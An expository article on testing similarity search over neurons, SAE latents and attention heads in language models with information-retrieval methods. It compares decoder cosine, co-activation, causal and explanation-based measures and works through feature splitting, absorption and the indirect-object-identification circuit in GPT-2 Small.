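# Evaluating similarity search over neurons, attention heads and features with information retrieval methods

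## What it means to search a model for similar components

Similarity search over model components is a technique in interpretability research, the field that studies how trained neural networks turn inputs into outputs. A researcher picks one component of a network, and a tool scores every other component against it using a formula called a similarity measure, then lists the highest scorers as "similar". The tool produces a list even when nothing else in the network resembles the chosen component, so researchers need a test of whether the listed components have related functions in the model. Search engine developers face the same problem and have long had a standard way to test rankings.

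### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) called the residual stream for each token position. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back, so later layers can use the results of earlier ones. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google DeepMind, the vector holds 2,304 numbers and passes through 26 layers. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more likely to come next.

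Two kinds of layers write to the residual stream. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process information within one position, while attention layers move information between positions (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*). A neuron is one unit of an MLP layer. In the simplest design, it takes a weighted sum of the values in the residual stream, applies a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed direction to the stream, scaled by the result.

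An attention head is one of several parallel units in an attention layer. Its query-key (QK) circuit compares the current position with earlier ones to determine how strongly the head attends to each. Its output-value (OV) circuit determines what the head copies from those positions into the current one. The best-known example is the induction head. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A appears again, the head attends to B and raises B's logit. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a looser version in Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 3.5. At the end of "gleam", the head attended to the line break after "dream" because of the shared vowel sound, and promoted another line break.

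Single neurons tend to be hard to interpret. When Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, looked through 50 random neurons of Claude 3 Sonnet, most fired in several unrelated contexts. Their alternative was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each unit of the dictionary, a latent, has two halves. The encoder decides how strongly latent $i$ fires on an activation vector $x$:

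$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i),$$

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The decoder gives the latent a direction $d_i$ to write, and the reconstruction is $\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$. A training penalty keeps most of the $f_i$ at zero. In the largest of the three SAEs, with about 34 million latents, fewer than 300 fired on an average token.

Many papers call SAE latents "features". *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a latent, which is the learned unit, from a feature, which is the property of the model that the latent may or may not capture. The paper also proves that two latents can share a decoder direction but never fire together, or fire in exact proportion but have orthogonal decoder directions.

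Ablation is one of the two main ways to find out what a component does to the output. Researchers set the component's contribution to zero, or to its average, and measure what changes. If little changes, either the model did not depend on the component for that input or other components made up for the loss.

Steering means adding to a component's contribution or amplifying it, then measuring what changes. When Templeton and colleagues held a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its maximum value, Claude 3 Sonnet described itself as the bridge.

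### What current tools return

Neuronpedia, an open-source platform that Johnny Lin created, is probably the easiest place to see a similarity list. It offers search over 50 million latents and other vectors. Lin (2025), in *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast*, describes three kinds of search that start from text: over the text explanations of latents, over the latents that fire on a passage the user types in, and over the top latents for each token of a passage. The search that starts from a component is on the component's own page, under the heading "Top Features by Cosine Similarity". The cosine between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The vectors here are decoder directions, and according to the documentation of Neuronpedia's *Inference Server*, the search covers only latents of the same SAE.

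For example, the page for latent 1661 of an SAE on layer 4 of Gemma-2-2B begins with an explanation by GPT-4o-mini, "the word 'similar' and its variations in context". The heading for the neighbour list comes next, with a note that the comparison runs against the same SAE, which has 16,384 latents. The page then shows the tokens whose logits the latent raises most: spellings of "similar" (around 2.1 to 2.2), followed by French "similaire" (1.81), Spanish "similares" (1.62), Portuguese "semelhante" (1.59) and German "ähnlichen" (1.54). The tokens it lowers are fragments such as "es" and "kette". The latent fires on 0.107% of tokens. The dashboard draws on 36,864 passages of 128 tokens each.

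From this we can reasonably guess that the latent fires on the word "similar" and promotes the same word in several languages. The tokens a latent promotes can differ more from those it fires on. For example, Neuronpedia explains a latent in the older model GPT-2 Small as "the term 'top'", but the tokens it promotes include "most", "ographical", "tier" and "drawer", the endings of "topmost", "topographical", "top tier" and "top drawer". A search by decoder cosine should find latents that promote similar continuations, which may or may not fire on "top". *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that the cosine does not test whether two latents are active on the same tokens or whether one changes the other.

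Other tools compare descriptions. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) uses a text-embedding model to convert the user's query and each latent's explanation into vectors, then ranks latents by the cosine between their explanation's vector and the query's. The ranking can only be as good as the explanations, which can be incomplete. For example, one latent with the explanation "references to plants and plant-related topics" also fired strongly on "plant" in the sense of a factory.

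SemanticLens, described in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025), works mainly on image classifiers. For each neuron, it collects the image patches that activate the neuron most, about 30 in the ImageNet experiments, and passes them to a model such as CLIP, which places images and text in a shared space. The average of the patches' positions represents the neuron. A user can then search with a word, a picture or another neuron, even one from a different network. A search for "watermark" returned neurons that respond to text printed over photographs.

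Attention heads have fewer such tools. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) introduced dashboards for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. Its finder ranks heads by fixed metrics, such as how strongly they behave like induction heads, but does not search for heads similar to a given one. The project *Motifs in Attention Patterns of Large Language Models* does this by computing handcrafted statistics of each head's attention patterns and using them to measure the distance between heads.

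### What people do with the lists, and what a wrong neighbour costs

One use of similarity search is finding duplicates. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports that in some SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, between 10 and 100 latents have a neighbour with a decoder cosine above 0.97. These latents look like candidates for merging, but merging false duplicates would lose a distinction that the model needs. Dreyer and colleagues give the example of zebra stripes and the stripes of a boarfish. Neurons for the two would look alike in a semantic space, yet a classifier that has to tell the animals apart may use them very differently.

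Researchers also use neighbours to choose groups of components to steer or ablate. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) starts from an important latent in layer 28 of Gemma-2-9B and steers its closest decoder neighbours in other layers. Both the cosine similarity and the steering effect tended to shrink with distance from layer 28. This gives only limited support for the neighbour list, because steering with nearly the same vector should have nearly the same effect, regardless of what normally activates the neighbouring latents.

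When a researcher removes a group of similar components to stop a behaviour, a wrongly included component causes damage that the researcher then attributes to the whole group, and a missed component lets the behaviour continue. Dreyer and colleagues encountered something like the second problem in a skin-cancer classifier. They removed 40 of the 512 neurons in its penultimate layer, the ones matching irrelevant cues such as rulers, plasters and reddened skin. Accuracy on clean melanoma images rose from 71.4% to 72.8%, but a red tint still cut accuracy on non-melanoma images by over 20%. The search may have missed neurons that carry the cue, or the cue may be spread thinly across all the remaining neurons, and the accuracy figures alone are not enough to tell which.

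A third use is finding a component's counterpart in another SAE or model. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) matched latents in Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope SAEs to latents in a new SAE, separately by decoder and encoder cosine similarity. Most latents with a high decoder match also had a high encoder match, but a smaller group matched different latents depending on the measure. Anyone who transfers a label or steering recipe to the wrong latent will be wrong about the second SAE and will have no warning of the error.

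Sometimes a latent has no single right match in another SAE. Templeton and colleagues found one "San Francisco" latent in their smallest SAE, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. They also found a group of earthquake latents in the two larger SAEs with no nearby analogue in the smallest. Decoder directions from two different models lie in different spaces, so a search across models has to use activations, descriptions or a common semantic space. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* uses text explanations to measure how similar independently trained SAEs are.

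The last use is finding counterexamples to test an explanation of a latent, which requires neighbours that are similar to the latent but fire on different text. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, treats an explanation as a classifier that should pick out the text on which a latent fires. Suppose a latent fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", and the explanation reads "the word stop". Random passages will rarely expose the error, since few of them contain "stop". EleutherAI therefore took counterexamples from the latent's nearest neighbours by decoder cosine. An unrelated neighbour makes this test about as weak as random text. A neighbour that fires on the same passages as the latent is worse, because those passages are not counterexamples and a correct explanation can fail. EleutherAI moved these results to an appendix because the method did not fully account for latents that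 fire together.

Evaluators have to specify which relation a search is meant to find before they can call a neighbour right or wrong. For example, a near-copy is a correct result in a search for duplicates but a wrong one in a search for counterexamples.

### How a search engine is tested

Information retrieval, the field behind search engines, evaluates them with a design that goes back to Cyril Cleverdon's experiments at Cranfield in England in the 1960s. The experimenter fixes a set of documents and a set of queries, runs every engine on them, has people judge whether the returned documents are relevant, and computes a score that is higher when relevant documents are near the top. The documents, queries and judgments form a test collection. Because they stay the same from engine to engine, a difference in score comes from the rankings. Each part has a counterpart in component search.

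| Testing a search engine | Testing component search |
|---|---|
| Documents | All components the tool may return, for example the 16,384 latents of one SAE |
| Query | A query component, for example latent 1661 |
| Engine | A similarity measure, for example decoder cosine |
| Relevance judgment | An assessor's grade for how far a candidate is functionally related to the query component |
| Score | How near the top the measure places the related components |

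Along with the model and the SAE, the collection has to include the text that goes through the model, because activations depend on it. Grading all 16,384 latents for each of fifty queries would take more than 800,000 judgments, so assessors grade only a pool of candidates from the top results of several similarity measures.

Relevance judgment is the hardest part to carry over from document retrieval. A person can read a document and decide whether it answers a query, but an assessor has to infer a latent's function from evidence such as the passages on which it fires or the tokens it promotes. Dreyer and colleagues asked people to compare neurons, and their computed similarity tracked the answers well, with correlations above 0.74. But the participants compared image patches, so their answers are evidence of whether two neurons respond to similar-looking things. The zebra and boarfish example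 shows that this is not the same as having the same function.

One kind of evidence alone may not reveal a component's function at all. EleutherAI describes a latent in the small model Pythia that fires on function words and punctuation with no visible pattern, but promotes the tokens "her", "she" and "herself". An assessor who saw only the passages where it fires would have no reason to group it with other latents for gender.

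Attention heads can be even harder to describe. Luger and colleagues re-examined a head that earlier work had described as measuring line width, and found that it also links the two halves of split years and the pieces of long words. It appeared to do this for all years from 1000 to 1999, but when they tested each year, they saw strong attention only up to 1986. They suspected that another head had a single general behaviour, but could not describe it precisely enough to test.

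Interventions alone do not settle the question either. In *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026) examined latents that other researchers had used to defend a model against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safety training). Most of the effective latents tracked position in the text rather than harmful intent.

The evidence that assessors use can also bias the result. Tools compute a latent's list of promoted tokens directly from its decoder direction, so two latents with nearly the same direction have nearly the same list. Decoder cosine will therefore tend to score very well when assessors grade from those lists.

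## Activation, weight and causal similarity measures

Neuronpedia ranks neighbours by decoder cosine, but a tool could rank the same candidates with other formulas, which would often change the top results. Activation similarity compares the tokens on which two components fire, weight similarity compares their parameters, and causal similarity compares how the model's output changes when a researcher removes each of them. A tool can also compare the components' text explanations.

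### Activation similarity

To measure activation similarity, a researcher runs text through the model and records the activation $f_i$ of each component at each token. The Pearson correlation of components $i$ and $j$ is

$$r(i,j) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(f_i-\mu_i)(f_j-\mu_j)]}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j},$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tokens and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of $f_i$. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, used it over 100 million tokens to look for the same neuron in GPT-2 models trained from five random seeds. The best match among tens of thousands of neurons will have a fairly high correlation even when there is no real counterpart. They therefore also found the best correlation with random mixtures of the other model's neurons, and subtracted it. In GPT-2 Medium, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons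 beat this baseline by more than 0.5. The top of any neighbour list is inflated in the same way.

Leaving out the means gives uncentred co-activation:

$$\rho(i,j) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_i f_j]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f_i^2]\;\mathbb{E}[f_j^2]}}.$$

SAE latents never have negative activations, so $\rho$ runs from 0 (the two never fire on the same token) to 1 (they fire in exact proportion). It nearly agrees with Pearson correlation for latents that fire rarely, but the two differ for latents that fire often. If two latents each fire with constant strength on a random half of all tokens, independently of each other, their Pearson correlation is 0 but their co-activation is 0.5. Neuron activations are seldom exactly zero, so Pearson is probably the safer choice for neurons.

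Both formulas are symmetric, so they can't show that one latent fires only where another does. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) added two asymmetric measures in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*. Sufficiency is how often the later-layer latent fires when the earlier one does, and necessity is how often the earlier one fires when the later one does. For example, a latent for the Baltic region in layer 1 of GPT-2 Small had a necessity of at least 0.999 for a latent for Estonia in layer 2. They also used Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens on which both latents fire divided by the number on which at least one does.

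Most of the computation goes into running enough text through the model. Balcells and colleagues used 10 million tokens and about 300,000 latents, which makes 3 trillion activations. That was too many to store, so they kept running sums for each pair of latents in adjacent layers. This still came to about 6 billion pairs and 100 GB of results for four measures. A search for one query component needs only the results for pairs that include that component.

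Rare latents are harder to compare. Between layers 4 and 5, 86% of pairs fired together ten times or fewer in the 10 million tokens. Increasing the sample to 100 million tokens changed the Pearson scores by only 0.00019 on average, but most pairs score near zero, so the average is weak evidence about the few highest-scoring pairs. The Neuronpedia page for latent 1661 draws on about 4.7 million tokens. If two latents that rare fired independently, they would both fire on about five of those tokens.

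### Weight similarity

The decoder cosine compares the directions that two latents write, and the encoder cosine compares the directions that make them fire:

$$s_{\mathrm{dec}}(i,j) = \frac{d_i\cdot d_j}{\|d_i\|\,\|d_j\|}, \qquad s_{\mathrm{enc}}(i,j) = \frac{w_i\cdot w_j}{\|w_i\|\,\|w_j\|}.$$

A neuron has input and output weights that a researcher can compare in the same way. These measures need no text. Ranking every latent in latent 1661's SAE takes about 38 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second. This speed probably explains much of decoder cosine's popularity.

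A cosine of 0.3 is far above the background in a space with 2,304 dimensions. Suvorikova and colleagues cite a bound by which the root-mean-square cosine between any 16,384 directions in that space is at least about 0.019.

Encoder and decoder rankings can disagree because a latent's encoder and decoder vectors often point in different directions. In an SAE studied in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), the mean cosine between the two was 0.57. It was lower for latents with close neighbours, since the encoder has to tilt away from the neighbours to distinguish the latent from them. The two rankings are therefore most likely to disagree in crowded regions, where a similarity search has the most close neighbours to find. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures the disagreement by matching the latents of two SAEs once by encoder and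 once by decoder, then counting how often both matchings give a latent the same partner.

Some choices made in matching studies may not suit a search tool. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, take the absolute value of the decoder cosine, so a latent and its exact opposite count as identical. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes nearly opposite pairs of latents, whose encoder and decoder cosines are both close to −1. In a search, taking the absolute value would move a latent's opposite from the bottom of the ranked list to the top.

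Song and colleagues also give each latent exactly one partner. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared this one-to-one matching with taking each latent's nearest neighbour. When a latent's assigned partner was not its nearest neighbour, this was because the nearest neighbour was already assigned to another latent. A search does not need this restriction, because one component can be a good answer to many queries.

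Decoder cosine similarity is also less reliable for comparing features from different layers. Balcells and colleagues suggest that the residual stream may gradually reorganise, so that the same direction comes to represent something else. They tried the measure across layers but dropped it after unpromising early results.

The deeper limitation, noted earlier, is that decoder cosine and co-activation do not constrain each other. Suvorikova and colleagues prove this with two small examples. In the first, the model's activation is a single direction with varying strength $z$. One latent fires on tokens where $z$ is at most 2, and another fires on the rest. They reconstruct the activation perfectly, with a decoder cosine of 1 and a co-activation of 0. In the second, the activation is always an equal mix of two perpendicular directions. Two latents, one for each direction, also reconstruct it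 perfectly, but the decoder cosine is 0 and the co-activation is 1. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that even a correct decoder direction does not guarantee that the encoder ever activates the latent.

### Causal similarity

Let $F$ be the rest of the model, which turns the activation vector $x$ at the SAE's layer into an output, usually the logits. Removing latent $i$ changes the output by

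$$e_i(x) = F\big(x - f_i(x)\,d_i\big) - F(x).$$

Suvorikova and colleagues define causal similarity as the normalised inner product of these changes:

$$s_{\mathrm{caus}}(i,j) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[e_i\cdot e_j]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|e_i\|^2\;\mathbb{E}\|e_j\|^2}}.$$

The score runs from −1 to 1. It is input-matched because the formula multiplies the two changes on the same input before averaging. Two latents therefore get a high score only if removing them has similar effects on the same inputs.

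This measure takes the most compute because each ablation requires running the later layers again. With 100 inputs for each of 16,384 latents, that is about 1.6 million runs. The evaluator also has to choose a baseline. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) feed the later layers the SAE's reconstruction with and without the latent. If they had compared the ablated reconstruction with the model's original activation, the difference would have included the SAE's reconstruction error.

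Normalisation discards the size of the effects, so two latents have a causal similarity of 1 even if removing one changes the output in the same direction but only half as much as removing the other. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) uses a distance instead, because size also matters when one latent is swapped for another. Working with image models, Li ablates a latent and then its match in another SAE, and divides the squared difference between the two output changes by the squared size of the first change. The pair passes if the result is at most 0.25. A match whose effect has the right direction but half the size scores exactly 0.25, so it just passes.

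A cheaper version replaces the real change with a straight-line estimate,

$$q_i(x) = -f_i(x)\,J(x)\,d_i,$$

where $J(x)$, the Jacobian, is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the activation vector. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) uses this kind of estimate, called attribution patching, to approximate the effects of many latents in parallel. *SAGE* (2024) puts the cost at two forward passes and one backward pass for every connection in the network at once. The saving depends on the output being a single number, such as the difference between two logits, because one backward pass gives the derivatives of only one number. A comparison over all the logits loses most of it.

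*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) found that the estimate had the same sign as the real ablation effect in 91–97% of cases where that effect was not zero. But the estimate can still be inaccurate, because removing a latent is a large step and the derivative gives the rate of change only at its start. Suvorikova and colleagues give the example $F(z) = z + Kz^3$ at $z = 0$, where the estimated effect of a step of −1 is −1 for any $K$, but the real effect is $-1-K$. Integrated gradients reduce this error by using derivatives at several points along the step, but they require more computation.

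The first-order version also shows how the different measures relate. Suppose the Jacobian is the same matrix $J$ for every input. It then comes out of the average, and Suvorikova and colleagues obtain

$$s_{\mathrm{caus}}^{\mathrm{lin}}(i,j) = \rho(i,j)\cdot\frac{Jd_i\cdot Jd_j}{\|Jd_i\|\,\|Jd_j\|}.$$

The fraction is the cosine between the two decoder directions after the rest of the model has transformed them. It lies between −1 and 1, so first-order causal similarity cannot exceed co-activation in magnitude. A pair with a co-activation of 0.1 cannot score above 0.1, no matter how similar its decoder directions are.

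The transformation can change the cosine substantially. Suppose two latents write $u + 0.1v$ and $u - 0.1v$, where $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular directions. Their decoder cosine is 0.98, but if the later layers respond only to $v$, the two latents have exactly opposite effects. The transformation can also map two perpendicular decoder directions onto the same output change.

In the special case where the output is just the activation vector at the SAE's own layer, nothing is transformed and the formula becomes co-activation times plain decoder cosine. Li builds a cheap test on the same product. The squared difference between what two latents add at that layer, relative to the size of what the original adds, is

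$$1 + r^2 - 2r\,s_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\rho,$$

where $r$ is the ratio of their overall activation strengths. With equal strengths, an error of at most 0.25 requires the product of cosine and co-activation to be at least 0.875. This test needs no run of the later layers.

In a real transformer the Jacobian changes from input to input, but Suvorikova and colleagues show that the bound still holds if each input is weighted in proportion to how strongly the output responds on that input. Removing a latent changes nothing on inputs where it doesn't fire, so two latents that never fire on the same input have a causal similarity of exactly 0, with no approximation needed.

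The score depends on what counts as one input. If an input is a single token and the change in prediction is measured only there, latents that never fire on the same token score 0. If an input is a whole passage, such latents may score well above 0, because one that fires on the third token and another that fires on the seventh can both change the prediction after the tenth.

### One latent split into four

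Wider SAEs often replace a broad latent with several narrower ones, as with the eleven San Francisco latents that Templeton and colleagues found. This is called feature splitting. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines it as the case where the narrower latents fire on sets of inputs that hardly overlap and together make up the set on which the broad latent fires. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks.

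Suppose a parent latent fires with strength 1 on each of four inputs. Another dictionary has four children in its place, each with the parent's decoder direction and each firing with strength 1 on one of the inputs. The two dictionaries write exactly the same vectors. The decoder cosine is 1 for every pair. For the parent and a child, the average product of activations is 1/4, and the mean squares are 1 and 1/4, so

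$$\rho = \frac{1/4}{\sqrt{1 \times 1/4}} = 0.5.$$

Suvorikova and colleagues prove that, in general, the co-activation is the square root of the child's share of the parent's energy (mean squared activation). A child with 1% of the energy scores only 0.1, although the parent fires whenever the child does. Sufficiency and necessity would describe the relation better, because they would capture both that the parent always fires when the child does and that a child in the four-way split fires a quarter of the times the parent does.

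Two siblings never fire together. Their co-activation is 0, and so is their input-matched causal similarity. Yet if removing any of them lowers the logit of the same word by the same amount, it seems odd to call them causally unrelated. An evaluator can get a different answer by averaging each latent's effects over the inputs on which that latent fires, and only then taking the cosine:

$$s_{\mathrm{avg}}(i,j) = \cos\big(\bar e_i, \bar e_j\big), \qquad \bar e_i = \mathbb{E}[e_i \mid f_i > 0].$$

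If the effect is the same on every input, all the averages are equal and every pair scores 1, including siblings. Suppose instead that the effect depends on the input because the latent helps the model copy a word from earlier in the prompt, and each of the four inputs has a different word to copy. If the four output changes are perpendicular and of equal size, the parent's average is a mixture of all four. Its cosine with a child's average is 0.5, and the cosine between two siblings is again 0.

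| Measure | Parent and child | Two siblings |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder cosine | 1 | 1 |
| Uncentred co-activation | 0.5 | 0 |
| Input-matched causal similarity | 0.5 | 0 |
| Cosine of average effects, same effect on every input | 1 | 1 |
| Cosine of average effects, perpendicular effect on each input | 0.5 | 0 |

Work by Hoang and colleagues suggests that a latent's effects usually vary across contexts. They removed the same latent in many contexts, using three types of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and examined the resulting logit changes. Few latents pushed the logits in one consistent direction. Latents linked to facts, such as the country a city is in, more often had effects confined to a few directions, while those linked to copying or to following a rule given in the prompt mostly had diffuse effects. If a latent raises a logit in half of its contexts and lowers it in the other half,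 these effects can cancel out, and the direction of the average is mostly noise. Anyone who ranks latents by average effects should therefore check how well the individual effects agree.

Real splits are also less tidy than this one. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) examined five coffee latents in one SAE. Their descriptions suggested that they had different roles, but their activations on words chosen to fit each description did not distinguish them. Latents like these overlap, so their co-activation would be well above 0.

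### Absorption

Absorption is harder to detect than splitting. In absorption, a general latent does not fire on some of the inputs it should cover, because a more specific latent fires on them instead. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a latent for female names that stops firing on "Lily" once another latent specialises in that name.

The sparsity penalty encourages combining latents that fire together, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains. Suppose a latent for female names and a latent for "Lily" have perpendicular decoder directions and would both fire with strength 1 on "Lily". The penalty is the sum of the activations, which is 2. A single latent that points halfway between the two directions can write the same vector with an activation of about 1.41, which lowers the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

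Let SAE A keep the two latents separate and let SAE B absorb "Lily". If "Lily" accounts for a quarter of the general latent's energy, the model that Suvorikova and colleagues use for absorption gives these similarities:

| Pair | Co-activation | Decoder cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Female names (A), names except "Lily" (B) | 0.87 | 1 |
| Female names (A), "Lily" (B) | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| "Lily" (A), "Lily" (B) | 1 | 0.71 |
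| Names except "Lily" (B), "Lily" (B) | 0 | 0.71 |

A search within SAE B compares the two latents in the bottom row. Co-activation and token-by-token causal similarity don't detect their connection, because the latents never fire together. Decoder cosine does detect it, because B's "Lily" latent now includes part of the direction for female names.

Co-activation makes the opposite error for the two "Lily" latents. They fire in exact proportion, but B's latent also includes the general latent's direction. Suvorikova and colleagues construct a case in which this addition reverses the latent's effect on an output. On the specific inputs, the general part is twice as strong as the specific part. A unit of the general direction raises the output by 1, and a unit of the specific direction lowers it by 1. Removing A's specific latent therefore raises the output, while removing B's lowers it, so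 their causal similarity is −1 even though their co-activation is 1.

Finding the gap takes independent labels, because a score between two latents does not show whether a latent is inactive through absorption or because its concept is missing. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes a method in which researchers train a probe, a simple classifier, to recognise a word's first letter from the model's activations. They then look for words that the probe classifies correctly but where that letter's main latents do not fire, and check whether another latent aligned with the probe fires instead.

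### Similarity between explanations

An evaluator can also compare the explanations of two components, using the kind of text embeddings that ConceptViz uses to match explanations to a query. If $t_i$ is the explanation of component $i$ and $T$ is the embedding model, the similarity is $\cos(T(t_i), T(t_j))$. Most of the work is in writing an explanation for each component. The evaluator can then compare components across layers and models.

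Broad explanations make unrelated latents look alike. *SAEExplainer* (2026) compared decoder cosines with explanation cosines for 2,000 latents from layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B. Latents with distant decoder directions had an average explanation similarity of 0.475 with Neuronpedia's explanations and 0.383 with the more specific explanations from the paper's own method. A score of 0.4 is therefore hard to interpret on its own, and changing the explainer can change the ranking even when the model stays the same.

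Wrong explanations can also hide a real relation. Balcells and colleagues list two latents in neighbouring layers of GPT-2 Small with a Pearson correlation of 0.71, although GPT-3.5 had explained one as the surname "Mul" and the other as terms related to the city of Varanasi. Song and colleagues asked a language model to rate how similar two explanations are, instead of using embeddings. This method may catch paraphrases better.

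### Measures for attention heads

A head has no single direction or activation, so it needs other formulas. The Composition Score compares a matrix $W$ from one head with a matrix $W'$ from a head in a later layer:

$$\mathrm{CS}(W', W) = \frac{\|W'W\|_F}{\|W'\|_F\,\|W\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Typically $W$ is the earlier head's OV matrix and $W'$ is the later head's QK matrix. A high score then means that the earlier head writes to directions that the later head uses to decide where to attend. This finds heads that work together, which often have quite different jobs. Induction heads, for instance, depend on earlier heads that attend to the previous token. A search for heads with the same job should compare weights of the same type, such as queries with queries or outputs with outputs.

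Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, argue that a few strong directions can dominate the Composition Score. Their alternative looks only at which directions a head can read or write. In GPT-2 Small, each of a head's weight matrices spans a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional residual stream. The smallest angle between a direction in one head's subspace and a direction in the other's is the first principal angle, $\theta_1$. The next, $\theta_2$, is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to those already used, and so on up to $\theta_{64}$. The Projection Kernel is

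$$\mathrm{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{64}\cos^2\theta_i = \|U^{\top}U'\|_F^2,$$

where the columns of $U$ and $U'$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces. If the subspaces share ten dimensions and are otherwise perpendicular, PK is 10.

Random subspaces of this size score about 5.3 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.11, so a score of 8 out of 64 is far above chance. But Yamagiwa and colleagues warn that even the most random-looking scores from trained weights have a noticeably different spread from those of random subspaces. PK gives every dimension equal weight, so it may count directions that a head hardly uses. It correlates strongly with the Composition Score over all pairs of heads, but weakly or negatively among pairs in the top 3% by either measure, which are the ones a search would return.

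Both measures take little compute and need no text, but they leave out the MLP layers and layer normalisation (the rescaling of the residual stream before it enters each layer). They also don't show which tokens a head acts on. In many recent models, several heads share key and value weights, so comparing those weights cannot distinguish these heads.

Attention patterns do show the tokens. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, take the matrix $A_h(p)$ of how much each position in prompt $p$ attends to each earlier one, flatten it into a vector, and average the cosine over a set of prompts $\mathcal{P}$:

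$$s_{\mathrm{att}}(h,h') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{p\in\mathcal{P}} \cos\big(\mathrm{vec}\,A_h(p),\ \mathrm{vec}\,A_{h'}(p)\big).$$

They used it to match heads between models trained from different seeds, but it works equally well within one model and needs only one forward pass per prompt. The scores of the best matches became sharply worse as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. Bali and colleagues attribute this to more varied interactions between tokens. Part of the effect may arise because the first token can attend only to itself and the next few have few tokens to attend to, so all heads have partly similar attention patterns on a short prompt.

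Some heads also direct much of their attention to the first token, which Gurnee and colleagues found effectively switches a head off. Two heads that are usually off will have very similar attention patterns, whatever they do when they are on. The pattern also doesn't show what the OV circuit copies, so two active heads can attend to the same word and pass on different information about it. Causal similarity can distinguish these heads if it is computed with each head's whole output in place of $f_i(x)\,d_i$. GPT-2 Small has only 144 heads, so this takes at most 144 extra runs per prompt.

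## Setting the relevance criterion, the queries and the pool

A measure based on attention patterns may rate two heads as similar when a causal measure does not, and which one is right depends on the purpose of the search. An evaluator therefore starts by writing a relevance criterion, the rule assessors use to decide what counts as functionally related. The evaluator then chooses the query components and the pool of candidates to grade. A careless choice of either can favour one measure over another.

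### What "functionally related" can mean

A well-studied group of heads in GPT-2 Small contains examples of most of the relations a user might want. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, looked at sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names. After "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", for example, the model should predict "Mary", the name that appears only once. They traced most of this behaviour to 26 attention heads that form a circuit, which is a set of connected components that together produce a behaviour.

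Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer, are name movers. At the end of the sentence, they attend to "Mary" and raise its logit. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Heads 10.7 and 11.10, the negative name movers, also attend to names but lower their logits.

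Other heads in the circuit are related to the name movers in less obvious ways. S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for the subject, here John) write information that steers the name movers' attention away from "John". Backup name movers contribute little until a researcher ablates the regular name movers, and then they copy the name themselves. Earlier in the circuit, duplicate-token heads and induction heads both signal that "John" has appeared before, but the duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John", while the induction heads attend to the word after it.

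The same two heads can be related in more than one way. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found in *Copy Suppression* that head 10.7 attends to an earlier word when the layers before it already predict that word, and then lowers that word's logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again, and the head's suppression makes "war" more likely. In the name task, then, the name movers have the opposite effect to the negative name movers but also supply the prediction that they suppress. When McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers, the negative heads had less to suppress, which accounted for 39% of the compensation by later heads.

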